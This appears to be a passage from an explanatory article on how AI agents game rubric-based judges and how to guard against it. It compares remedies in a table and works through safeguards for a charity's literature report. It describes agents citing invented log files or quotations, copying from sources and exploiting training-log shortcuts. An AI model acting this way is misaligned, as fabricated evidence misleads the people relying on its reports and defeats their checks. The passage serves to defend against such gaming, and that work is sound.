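A rubric can put an agent in the same position by requiring something impossible. If the logs are gone, an honest agent can't meet the criterion "states the cause". The rubric should then give credit for a documented explanation of what is missing. All of Vaid's tasks involved code, so it isn't known whether rejected reports spread misleading habits as these programs did.

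Training requires similar caution because the obvious penalty for a shortcut found by searching the training log may create another shortcut, as the penalty for copying from sources did.

### The same fault under each remedy

The answer that cites an invented log file shows how much the remedies differ.

| Remedy | Main cost | Would it stop the invented log? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack and repair the rubric | Many model calls per question, before training | Only if the attacker tries this fault, and the judge can recognise it later |
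| Criteria against known tricks | Writing and updating the list | Only if invented sources are on the list and the judge can recognise them |
| Random dropout of criteria | Almost nothing | No |
| Executable checks | Building and testing the checks | Yes, if a check looks for the file |
| Removing rejected work from view | Little, but untested | No, though other agents would no longer see it |

### Safeguards for one literature report

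Suppose a charity wants to know whether insulating homes reduces winter hospital admissions. A research agent will search for studies, write ten pages with 40 citations, and revise until a judge passes the report. Nobody will train the model, so dropout doesn't apply, and the charity can focus on the criteria, the evidence and how to handle rejected drafts.

The charity writes the rubric itself and saves a copy. It then asks a different model to write a report that meets every criterion but misleads the reader. If that report cites only studies that found a benefit, the charity adds a criterion requiring any report to describe the strongest study that found no benefit, or list the searches that failed to find one.

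Next, it replaces opinions with checks where it can. One program confirms that each cited paper exists, and another searches the paper for the quoted passage. For each citation, the judge receives the claim and the surrounding text from the paper, but not the agent's account of how carefully it worked.

No program can check that the report covers all the important studies, so that requirement stays marked as unknown. The charity can still estimate coverage with an outcome measure. Before the agent starts, the charity lists ten relevant papers it already knows and doesn't show them to the agent. If the report cites six of them, the agent may have found about 60% of such papers. With only ten papers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%, and the estimate will be too high if the charity knows mainly the famous studies.

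If a check finds an invented quotation, the charity starts a new conversation that includes a note about the fault but not the rejected draft. The rubric also lets the agent say that the evidence is missing. After three rounds, a person reviews the report whether or not the judge has passed it.

The reviewer needs to open some of the papers, because a genuine quotation can still misrepresent a study. If 4 of the 40 citations do this, checking five at random gives a 43% chance of finding at least one, and checking ten gives a 70% chance. The reviewer should start with the few studies on which the conclusion depends, then use the remaining time for a random sample.
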